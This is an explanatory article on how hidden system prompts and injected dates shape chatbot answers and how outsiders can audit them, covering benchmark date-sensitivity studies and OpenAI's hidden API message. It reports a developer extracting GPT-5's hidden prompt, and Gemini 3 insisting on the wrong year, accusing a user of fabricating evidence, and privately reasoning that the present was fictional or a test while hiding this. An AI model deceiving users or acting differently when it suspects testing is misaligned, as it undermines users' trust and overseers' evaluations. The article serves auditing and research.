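# How system prompts and injected context such as dates change chatbot outputs, and how far outsiders can audit them

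## What a chatbot reads before the user's question

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the software a company has built around it. The model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The software assembles that text, and the user's question is usually a small part of it. The question comes after the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that a company has written and that the user normally never sees. The software also adds *injected context*, meaning facts such as today's date, the user's location or notes from earlier conversations.

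Companies have ordinary reasons for adding text before the user's question. A model has no information about the world after its training ends, and a shop wants its assistant to talk about the shop. But the added text can also change answers in ways the user cannot notice, and a researcher who tests a model without it may be testing something other than what the public uses. Working out how much the text changes answers, or how much people outside the company can find out about it, requires a fairly exact picture of what goes into the model.

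*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial system prompts, distinguishes the system prompt from the user prompt, which is the message a person types in the moment. The system prompt is in place before any exchange starts, stays there across conversations, and is invisible to the user.

### From the chat window to the model

Suppose someone types "What changed in the tax rules this year?" into the help window of an imaginary bookkeeping app called Tallybook. The question doesn't name a country or a year, so anything specific in the answer has to come from somewhere else.

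The *provider* is the company that hosts the model and answers requests to it. The *operator*, here Tallybook, is the company that builds a product on that model. In a provider's own app, such as Claude's, the provider is also the operator.

A chatbot usually reads the provider's instructions first, and these can bear closely on a tax question. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is the published system prompt for one model in the Claude apps. In the version of November 9, which followed one from ten days earlier, Anthropic instructs the model to give facts on financial and legal questions instead of confident recommendations, and to note that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor. Another passage gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and tells it to direct people to web search for anything newer, which would include a tax change announced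 in October. The same passage has a placeholder for the current date and time. A user who gets a cautious reply with a pointer to web search might attribute the caution to the model's character, though at least some of it is written in a document that Anthropic can edit.

Next come the operator's instructions. Tallybook sends them through an *API*, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. OpenAI calls them a *developer message*. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public rulebook for how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Some of the document's own rules come first, and no message may override them. Next are system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then developer messages, then user messages, and last a set of defaults that context alone can override. Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. So if Tallybook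 forbids talk of rival apps, the user should not be able to lift the ban by asking, but a hidden message from OpenAI would outrank Tallybook's.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which each party sees only the instructions it contributed and, depending on the arrangement, nobody is well placed to know all of them.

Software can inject the year and the country by writing them into the opening text or by giving the model a tool to look them up. Claude's app seems to look up at least some of this context. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes an instruction telling the model to search for a suitable tool before concluding that it has no access to the person's location, memory or calendar. The country in a tax answer could then come from a lookup made after the opening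 text, and someone with a copy of that text would not find it there.

A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, and the model needs a description of each one. In a post on advanced tool use, Anthropic put the definitions of more than 50 tools at about 72,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), all of which the model reads before it starts work. Willison points out that Anthropic leaves these descriptions out of its published prompts, which makes them easy to overlook. When Willison asked Claude for an exact list, it named 23 tools, including web search, weather, recipes and a search of past conversations. Because the model wrote that list itself, it is good evidence that tools of this kind exist but weaker evidence for the exact wording of their descriptions.

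The model also reads the conversation so far. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so software has to send the earlier turns again each time. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a second request about the weather repeats the original question and the model's tool call, and adds the result. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, according to OpenAI, software shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

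A user's message may also contain text the user didn't write. In the Claude apps, Anthropic can append a reminder to the user's message in a long conversation to help the model keep following its instructions. The system prompt also includes a warning that users can imitate these reminders. Before any of this text reaches a model, software called a *router* may have chosen which of several models will answer the request.

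### The assembled text

A *chat template* is the fixed format that joins all these messages into the single text a model reads. OpenAI's guide to the *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the template for the company's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. In this template, each message starts with a marker and a role name. A second marker separates this header from the content, and a third ends the message. The system message contains the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff and the current date. The developer message contains what most people would call the system prompt, plus the operator's tools.

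Here is what Tallybook's request might contain, in that order. All the wording is invented.

| Role in the template | Who supplies it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System | Provider | You are an assistant built by Northlight. Knowledge cutoff: May 2026. Current date: 5 December 2026. On legal and financial questions, give facts and no recommendations. |
| Developer | Operator | You are the help assistant of Tallybook, a bookkeeping app. Keep answers under 120 words. Do not discuss other bookkeeping apps. |
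| Developer, continued | Operator's software, from the user's account | User location: Cork, Ireland. Memory: self-employed translator; asked about home-office costs in March. |
| Developer, continued | Operator | Tool: search_guides. Searches Tallybook's tax articles. Input: a search phrase. |
| User, then assistant | Stored conversation | (An earlier question about recording the purchase of a laptop, and the reply to it.) |
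| User | User | What changed in the tax rules this year? |
| Assistant | Template | (An opening marker with nothing after it.) |

Leaving the earlier turns aside, the user wrote 8 of these 78 words. The user's share would be far smaller in a real product, since Claude's published prompt alone is several thousand words long. Small edits to the other text can change the reply. If the date were a month later, "this year" would mean 2027, about which the model has no training data. Without the location line, the reply might cover the United States, or ask which country the user means.

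The opening marker in the empty last row indicates that a reply comes next, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Without the marker, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

### Why instructions have no channel of their own

That oddity follows from how the model works. It has no separate input for orders and another for questions. In the words of Hugging Face, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

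p(next token | system text, developer text, earlier turns, question, reply so far)

Software then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation. An instruction, a date, a tool description, or a stray remark from ten turns ago can all affect the output by shifting the probabilities for the next token.

The markers let the model distinguish a developer message from a user message, and careful software prevents users from producing the reserved markers by typing them. But a model gives more weight to the higher-ranked role because its developers trained it on examples in which it did so, so the ranking is a strong tendency that can fail. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Neumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which models struggled to follow complex constraints, particularly in long dialogues.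 The markers themselves also work only through training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models, trained from the same base model, that use different markers and would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

Suppose the reply to the tax question begins with "In" and only three tokens can follow, with probabilities invented here for illustration. Without a date line, the model gives "2025" a probability of 0.60, "2026" 0.30 and "Ireland" 0.10. Adding the hidden date line triples the probability of "2026", the correct year, to 0.90 and lowers "2025" and "Ireland" to 0.05 each.

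Engineers usually work with the logarithm of a token's probability, called its *logprob*. For "2026", the logprob rises from ln 0.30 = −1.20 to ln 0.90 = −0.11. A logprob is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logprob of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Some APIs return logprobs with the text, but many do not.

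Software normally picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the original probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the software in principle always picks the most likely token. In practice, servers process many requests together, and tiny numerical differences can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

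Sampling is the main difficulty in auditing a chatbot. With the original three probabilities, two requests with the same visible and hidden text would continue with different tokens 54% of the time (1 − 0.60² − 0.30² − 0.10²). Two people who compare screenshots and find different answers have therefore learned almost nothing about hidden text.

### Three ways to reach a model

How much of the assembled text a person can see or set depends on how they access the model. A consumer app may include every layer, while the user controls only their own message, some preferences, and perhaps a switch for memory or web search.

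A developer who uses the API writes most of the text that precedes the user's question, but not necessarily all of it. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into API requests and notes that developers may be unaware of them. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that one such message appeared to include the current date in August 2025.

Anthropic's API also adds text when a request includes tools, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. The API builds a system prompt that starts with Anthropic's own sentence about the available tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt and the tool configuration. In the default setting, Anthropic lists the addition as 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 675 for the older Opus 4.7, and none if the request has no tools. An operator who switches models therefore also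 changes the text around their prompt, even if they keep the prompt itself the same. Anthropic charges for these tokens, so a developer can at least see that text was added, but nothing forces a provider to count text it would prefer not to disclose.

The third route is an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Here the user controls the whole template, and the Hugging Face software can print the assembled string before the model receives it. Convenience tools fill in the template by default, so a user who never checks the string may be sending a system message they did not write. The user still cannot remove the model's training. OpenAI advises keeping the gpt-oss identity line, which names the model as ChatGPT, and warns that the models will not work correctly outside their format.

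Auditors can also run their own copy of an open-weight model with a known template and use it as a *reference*, a trusted version to compare with a suspect *endpoint* (one address at which a provider serves one named model). Outsiders cannot make such a copy of a closed model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so an auditor has to compare sets of answers. A *two-sample test* is a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. One version, the permutation test, requires little more than counting.

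Suppose an auditor sends Tallybook the tax question four times on Monday and four times on Friday, and counts the words in each reply. Monday's replies have 41, 44, 46 and 52 words, an average of 45.75. Friday's have 50, 55, 58 and 61, an average of 56. The 10.25-word gap could mean that something changed between the two days, or it could be due to chance in sampling.

If nothing changed, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight replies could have been Monday's. There are 70 ways to choose those four. The auditor calculates the gap for each and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. Only one other grouping qualifies, with 41, 44, 46 and 50 together and a larger gap of 11.25. Swapping the days in either grouping gives a gap of the same size, so the count is four out of 70, or 0.057.

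This fraction is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. It is not the probability that nothing changed, which would also depend on how often companies change things. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this auditor's result just misses. But eight replies are too few to conclude from this that Tallybook's chatbot stayed the same. With three replies a day, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10, so no result could count as significant. With 50 a day, there are about 10²⁹ groupings, too many to list, so software tries a few thousand random ones.

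A *false positive* occurs when a test flags an unchanged model as changed, or an honestly served model as substituted. The 0.05 threshold allows a false positive rate of up to 5% in tests of unchanged endpoints. That may be tolerable for a single test, but an auditor who ran 20 independent tests on an unchanged endpoint, each with a 5% error rate, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes the test to miss more real changes, unless the auditor pays for more requests.

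The choice of measurement matters as much as the threshold. Word counts would show that Tallybook had dropped its 120-word limit, but would probably miss a new instruction to favor one kind of tax advice. Logprobs, where an API returns them, take far fewer queries. Estimating a probability of 0.30 from 100 sampled replies leaves a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, while a single logprob gives the probability directly, apart from small numerical noise.

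Injected context can also mislead an auditor into thinking a company changed something. Friday's date line differed from Monday's. If the date affects the replies, the two sets come from different distributions, and a good enough test will correctly detect a difference even though nobody at either company changed anything.

### Four questions an outsider may ask

It helps to be clear about what the auditor wants to know, because evidence that settles one question may be useless for another.

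The best evidence of what the hidden text says is a copy, whether the company published it, someone leaked it or the model recited it. Recited copies need care, because Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model's replies about its own prompt are unreliable. They quote a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggests to operators, which tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are confidential. Published copies are also limited. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version per current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and leaves the other versions unpublished.

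It is sometimes easier to tell whether there is any hidden text at all. If a model gives today's date when the developer sent no date and no tools, it must have received the date from another source. But a hidden instruction about tone would leave no such sign, so failing to find hidden text is weak evidence that there is none.

An auditor can check whether something changed by running a two-sample test on old and new replies to the same questions. This does not require a copy of the prompt or a reference model, but the test cannot show what changed.

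Identifying which model answered is harder than it looks. Asking the chatbot is almost useless, because the name it gives may come from its prompt. Claude's prompt, for example, opens with the name of the model the user has selected. Comparing the chatbot's answers with a reference is better evidence, but a mismatch has at least two possible explanations. The endpoint may be running a different model, or it may be running the right model with a prompt that the reference lacks. The auditor who finds longer replies on Friday has the same problem. Northlight may have swapped the model or edited its system prompt, Tallybook may have dropped its word limit, or the app may have stored a new memory about the user after Monday's questions.

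## How much the date alone changes test scores

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had become lazy, giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. In a December 8 post reprinted by Science Times (2023), OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended any change. Some users proposed the "winter break" hypothesis, that the model might have learned from its training text that people put off work in December, and that the date in its system prompt might be enough to make it do the same.

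Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested the idea through OpenAI's API. In a post that Willison reproduced, Lynch described giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task every time, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Lynch collected 477 replies for each month. The May replies averaged 4,298 in length (the post gives no unit) and the December replies 4,086. A t-test comparing the two means gave a p-value below 0.0000003. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* put the difference at 5%.

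Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result with 240 replies and could not. He also objected that reply lengths do not follow a bell curve, which would rule out a t-test. A test suited to such data showed no difference in length, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023). The objection to the t-test is less damaging than the failed replication, because averages of 477 replies follow a bell curve closely even when the lengths themselves do not. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of about 630 for single replies. At that level, an experiment with 240 replies per month would detect a true difference of 212 about 95% of the time, or about 75% of the time if the 240 covered both months.

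Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small and could be chance. Fortune (2024) still mentioned Lynch's test in February. Even a reliable difference would not have established a seasonal effect, because Lynch compared one May prompt with one December prompt on a single task, and any two dates might produce different lengths for reasons unrelated to winter. To find out whether December is special, someone would have to test many other dates too.

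### Every date of 2024

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, with every date from January 1 to December 31, 2024. They put "Current date:" and the date in the system message and changed nothing else between runs. They measured the quality of the answers, not their length.

Three of the six datasets are multiple choice. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. For these, the researchers didn't have the models write answers but took the letter the model gave the highest probability after the word "Answer:". In GSM8K, the models solved math word problems step by step. In HumanEval, they wrote Python functions, which the researchers ran against a set of checks. The last dataset tests translation from English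 and is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also had the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, look for questions whose answers depend on the current date, and it found none.

The table shows the gap between a model's best and worst date, in percentage points except for translation.

| Test | Smallest gap of the nine models | Average gap | Largest gap |
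|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.38 | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | 2.43 | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.33 | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K (math) | 3.03 | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval (code) | 1.83 | 4.81 | 7.32 |
| English to Czech | 0.58 BLEU | 1.88 BLEU | 2.84 BLEU |

GPT-OSS 120B has the largest gap on every test here except HumanEval, so being large doesn't protect a model from this effect. Its 6.06-point gap on GPQA is weaker evidence, though, because the model was close to guessing, and small changes to a prompt can easily change its answers in that state. Without any date, it got only 32.3% of the questions right, while guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers, but this setup gave it no room to.

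The rankings changed as well. When the prompt gave the date as June 26, 2024, Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU and GPT-OSS 120B second. With June 27, they swapped places and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. The top two models were only 0.7 points apart when neither had a date in its prompt.

### How a date reaches an unrelated answer

An irrelevant date usually shifts next-token probabilities too little to change a model's answer. But if a model gives answer B a probability of 41% and answer C 40%, a shift of one percentage point from B to C changes the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was less confident on MMLU questions where its answer varied with the date. It gave its chosen letter an average probability of 42% on those questions, compared with 84% on questions where its answer stayed the same all year. The pattern is less clear in Gemma 3 4B, which gave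 its answers an average probability of 89% even when they changed with the date.

The date is more likely to change the result when replies are longer, because one changed word near the start can lead to different reasoning. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026), a separate study of six open-weight models, gives an example from a small Llama model. The question was where x² + 1 equals zero in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With the date February 10, 2025, the model calculated 1² + 1 = 2, wrote that this is not zero, and answered that there is no solution. With February 12, it wrote that the same sum equals 0 and chose the correct answer, x = 1.

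This may be why chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, did not help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had expected the reasoning to dilute the date's influence, but when they tried it with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the scores varied more from date to date than without it. Few-shot prompting, which includes some solved examples in the prompt, made little difference overall. With five examples, the average gap on the multiple-choice tests fell from 2.52 points to 2.27, but the gap for Llama 3.1 8B grew from 2.88 to 3.40.

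### No season and no best date

If models had learned to give worse answers in December, their scores should fall together toward the end of the year. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for such a trend in the 27 combinations of nine models and three multiple-choice tests. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, where 0 means no trend and 1 or −1 a perfect one. They also checked whether different models did well on the same dates. Two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. The result was the same when they compared one model's scores on two different tests.

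So there is no sign of a seasonal effect on accuracy, although GPT-4 Turbo was not among the models tested. If Lynch's shorter December replies were real, they could reflect the same arbitrary sensitivity. Zahran and colleagues found that the length of an individual answer differed by an average of 5% to 27% between two ordinary dates, depending on the model. Their figure ignores whether answers got longer or shorter, so it isn't directly comparable with Lynch's averages. But in a test with only one task, a shift in length can't be offset by opposite shifts on other tasks.

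The date's effects, though arbitrary, show some patterns. The correlations with the time of year ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, which suggests that neighboring dates sometimes have similar effects, perhaps because they share a month. In the two Llama models that Zahran and colleagues studied, the month explained about half of the variation in how strongly a date shifted the output. In Mistral's model, the year explained most of it. These month and year findings describe the size of the shift, and a large shift can improve a score as easily as lower it.

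### An ordinary difference between two days

The 14-point gap is the distance between the best and worst of some 365 runs, so it overstates how much a score would typically change from one day to the next. The gap between extremes also grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, two runs picked at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of 365 are about 5.9 standard deviations apart.

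Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.78% for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The model scores about 67% on this test, so the standard deviation is about 0.52 points (0.0078 × 67). Scores for two random dates would then differ by about 0.59 points (1.13 × 0.52). The gap between the best and worst dates is 2.11 points, more than three times as large.

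The number of questions also matters, and the gaps in *Dating the Model* seem to come from much smaller tests than the full datasets listed in an appendix, which have 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K. Of the paper's 18 MMLU gaps, with and without solved examples, 16 are multiples of 1/285. A gap of 1.40 points is four questions out of 285, 2.11 is six and 3.51 is ten. On the full test, one question would be worth only 0.007 points, and there would be no reason for the gaps to fall on these steps. Likewise, eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, and 132 questions would be a tenth of that dataset. The smaller test size remains an inference because some other scores in the paper do not fit 285 questions, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

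On 285 questions, the ordinary difference of 0.59 points is fewer than two questions. The choice of questions alone gives a score of around 80% on a test that short a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so the ranking of closely matched models is doubtful on any date. If the date affects each question independently, the variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The 2.11-point gap would then be about 0.3 points on all of MMLU, and the 14.42-point gap about 4.6 points on all of GSM8K.

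Another problem with the math result is that a large part of it could be ordinary sampling noise. On the tests where models wrote out their answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used each model's usual random sampling but fixed the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. A repeat with the same date and seed gave an identical reply, so they concluded that any variation came from the date alone. The date did trigger the variation, but once a new date changes a single word, the remaining random choices apply to a different text, and the reply is in effect a fresh draw. If a model had a 92% chance of solving each of 132 problems, its best and worst scores over 365 reruns with fresh random choices and no date would typically be about 14 points apart. This is only a rough guide, because real models are more likely to solve some problems than others, which would reduce the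 gap. Running each date with several seeds would separate the date's effect from sampling noise.

Zahran and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making the models always pick the most likely token. They compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026 on four tests of 96 questions each, and counted the questions that switched between right and wrong. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% switched, or about six in 96. The score moved by a median of only 2.3 points, because most of the switches canceled out. If six questions were each equally likely to turn right or wrong, the score would change by a similar amount, 2.0 points on average. When the date moved by a single day, 4.3% of questions switched.

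None of the ordinary dates lowered any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with its baseline date, though 96 questions are too few to rule out small losses. An unlucky pair of dates can still show an alarming gap. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 49.0% with one date and 72.9% with another. With the lower-scoring date, 42 of its 96 replies never reached a final answer, compared with 28 with the baseline date.

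Much larger losses occurred only with dates that a working clock would not supply. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million dates for the ones that disturbed each model's output most. January 17, 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on their MMLU questions by 36.5 points, mostly because the model refused to answer. The model's template states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the date, and the model cited the mismatch in some of its refusals. Refusals did not cause comparable losses in the other four models.

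### The date compared with other small changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than several technical details known to affect results. They compared these effects on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using MMLU. The coefficient of variation was 0.78% for the date, 0.61% for batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together), 0.52% for numerical precision and 0.48% for the type of graphics processor. On a test of 285 questions, the gap between date and batch size is about a third of one question. The figures for precision and processor also rest on three settings each, too few for a reliable estimate of spread. Zahran and colleagues found no detectable difference between the effects of date and batch size. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2% of questions, almost the same share as moving the date by one day.

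Six wordings of the system prompt, from an empty one to "You are a helpful assistant" and longer instructions, gave the same figure as the date, 0.78%. Changing the order of the answer options gave 0.75%, and different user locations had effects of similar size in a preliminary test. The models' scores without a date also fell within the range of their scores with one. This suggests that the models respond to almost any change in the text before the question, and that the date has no special effect. The date stands out because it changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

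### One week with GPT-5.1

To see whether the effect extends to a closed model, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API from December 3 to 9, 2025. They left the system prompt empty, but the model could still state the date. They turned reasoning off, set the temperature to 0 and ran the three multiple-choice tests twice on each date. The two runs on the same date always had matching scores, but scores varied between dates by up to 4 points on GPQA.

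That gap is large for seven days. The nine open-weight models had an average gap of 3.80 points on GPQA over a whole year, and the gap between the highest and lowest of seven runs should be less than half that of 365. Either GPT-5.1 is unusually sensitive to the date or something else changed during the week. The matching repeats make random variation unlikely, but they don't rule out a cause that lasted all day.

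Other causes are plausible for a model that runs on a company's servers. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average score, with a swing of 14% of the full scale. A date line cannot explain differences between morning and evening. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power when their servers are busy, for instance by using compressed versions of a model, but they could not observe this, and they tested only one problem. The decisive experiment for GPT-5.1 would be to control the hidden date line and try several dates on the same day.

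### Fixing the date and reporting it

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise researchers who control the chat template to remove the date and leave the rest unchanged, or to fix the date and report it with the results. Zahran and colleagues also recommend fixing, recording and reporting the date, but hardly anyone does. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that used models with templates that insert the current date. Thirteen name the graphics processor, but none gives the date.

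It can be hard to tell which date, if any, a model received. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among the models whose templates insert the current date, but according to Zahran and colleagues, its template inserts July 26, 2024 unless other software supplies a different date. A researcher who never sets the date is therefore testing with an old one. Qwen3's default template has no date. Yet when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a Qwen3 model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, the model's output included the current date even though the system prompt was empty.

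A fixed date makes a result repeatable, but the score still depends on which date the researcher chose. Averaging scores over a dozen dates and reporting the spread would give a better estimate of how well a model performs in everyday use, and using more questions would be better still. These tests are not easy to run through a provider's API, because a fixed date in the developer's prompt can conflict with the one the provider injects, as a developer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*.

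## The hidden date in OpenAI's API and what developers can override

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, developers noticed that the model could give the current date. On August 15, Willison sent it "current date" through the API, with no system prompt, and it replied "2025-08-15". The date must have come from hidden text. When he repeated the request with a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden text rather than replacing it.

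### The text that developers extracted

GPT-5 did not readily repeat the hidden text when asked, but Tommy Hughes extracted a version, which Willison published. It contains the date, a sentence identifying the model as an assistant accessed through an API, and a setting called "oververbosity". The setting runs from 1 for minimal answers to 10 for the most detailed ones, and it was set to 3. Under the instructions, this value is a default, and the model should defer to any length that a user or developer requests. The last line, "Juice: 64", has no explanation.

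A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, has a copy with the same date that gives in full a sentence missing from Hughes's version. According to this copy, the model should avoid tables, Markdown (notation for headings and bold text) and LaTeX (notation for formulas) unless someone explicitly requests them, because an app might be unable to display special formatting. It also lists the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2024.

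Willison could not confirm the extracted text but suspected it was accurate. Similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When Willison asked GPT-5 to explain its oververbosity setting, its answer was about 3 out of 10, though the question had not mentioned a number. This answer is only modest evidence that the text is accurate, because a model that gives short answers might produce a low number anyway.

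OpenAI appears to have rewritten the message for later models. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer posted a version for GPT-5.2 with instructions to be concise, avoid emojis, and leave out openings such as "Great question". These instructions apply unless a user or developer explicitly overrides them. The length setting is still 3.

The hidden text can also be wrong. According to the forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and attributed the date to its system prompt. OpenAI's documentation puts the cutoff 14 months later, at August 31, 2025. The developer who started the thread complained that the model did not reliably state facts from after June 2024, and another participant reproduced the wrong cutoff. A developer who sees this behavior would probably blame the model's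 training, when the cause may be one line of text that OpenAI could easily correct.

### The case for adding a date

OpenAI gave its reasons for an earlier injection after developers noticed it in GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. A developer sent the model a system message containing only "Hello!", and it replied by confirming that its training data went up to October 2023. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI employee confirmed that the company added a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message, and the model was answering that sentence.

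The employee explained that without this sentence, the model lacked information about the limits of its knowledge and was more likely to make mistakes about the past year. OpenAI could have advised developers to add the sentence themselves, but that fix would have depended on every developer reading the documentation. The employee said OpenAI normally wanted to give developers full control over a model's input, and called the failure to document this exception "definitely a miss". The employee promised to suggest a public page listing any such changes to prompts.

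The date has a similar justification. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people go on using them for a year or more, so a model that has to guess the date will tend to guess too early. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes an example from April 2025. While working on a script, Google's Gemini 2.5 dismissed dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and blamed the user's clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologized but still placed April 3, 2025 about a year in the future.

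Gemini 3 did something similar in November 2025, when it denied to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles and images, it replied that he had generated them with AI and pointed out details that supposedly gave them away. It stopped denying the year only after he turned on its search tool. In his account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy mentions that this version of the model may have had an outdated system prompt. If so, a correct date line might have prevented the argument.

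But models sometimes reason as if the date in their prompt were false. The same article describes a case involving Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. Gemini 3's system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, but the model's written reasoning still treated Blair's newsletter as fiction set in the future. Its visible answer contained ordinary editing suggestions and no hint of this. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* has similar examples from February 2026. In one, the model's reasoning counted the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after using many tokens on the theory that the present was hypothetical.

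These are anecdotes about one company's models. They are a fair reason to supply the date, but not to stop developers from changing it. OpenAI could insert the date only when a developer leaves it out, or rank its own date line below the developer's. Either would still help developers who never think about dates, which was the employee's concern about GPT-4o mini.

According to the developer thread *TO OPENAI*, the cutoff line makes models refuse to use newer documents that an app has supplied, and the date line breaks scheduling apps for customers in other time zones. The thread also objects that the hidden date could raise costs. A provider can store its work on the start of a prompt and reuse it, at a lower price, for later requests that start the same way. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.5* therefore advises putting fixed text first and changing text last. The hidden date sits near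 the start of every prompt, so all the stored work could become useless when the date changes at midnight UTC, the international reference time. The thread has no measurements to show that this happens.

### What the ranking lets a developer change

In September 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI changed the ranking of authority in its Model Spec. Until then, the document's own fixed rules and OpenAI's system messages had equal authority. OpenAI renamed the top level "root" and placed it above "system", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The latest revision, on August 18, 2026, deals mainly with teenagers, false premises, and being clear about a model's abilities. OpenAI's summary of that revision mentions no change to the ranking.

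OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which exist at the root or system level and are mostly prohibitions. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. For example, OpenAI has a default against abusive language, but a user who asks the model for a roast should generally get one.

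Tone, length and formatting are defaults in the extracted messages, so developers can override them. Tallybook, the imaginary bookkeeping app, can require formal replies of under 120 words even if the hidden text contains a different recommendation. It is less clear whether developers can override the date. In the extracted copies, the date appears in a high-ranking message with no clause about deferring to the developer. If a lower-ranking message gives another date, the model has to infer whether it is a correction, a pretense or a mistake.

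| Part of the hidden text | What OpenAI has confirmed | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current date | GPT-5.5 knows the current date in UTC | State another date, which only some models accept |
| Answer length | The API has a verbosity setting, with a default of medium | Change the setting or give a word limit |
| Formatting and tone | Nothing in its guides to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 | Ask for something else, since the reported text gives way |
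| Knowledge cutoff | It added a cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini | Supply newer documents, which the model may still doubt |

OpenAI confirms the date only indirectly. Its GPT-5.5 guide tells developers to drop the current date from their prompts because, according to OpenAI, the model already knows it. The guide does not explain how the model knows or mention a hidden message. Similarly, the documented verbosity setting shows that developers can control length, but it does not confirm that the number 3 appears in the model's input.

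### Four models and a false date

In February 2026, the developer who started the thread about broken evaluations needed an agent to treat the same fixed date as today's date on every run. The agent had to read search results from a particular day and choose the best next date for an appointment. If the model used a different current date on each run, the correct answer would change.

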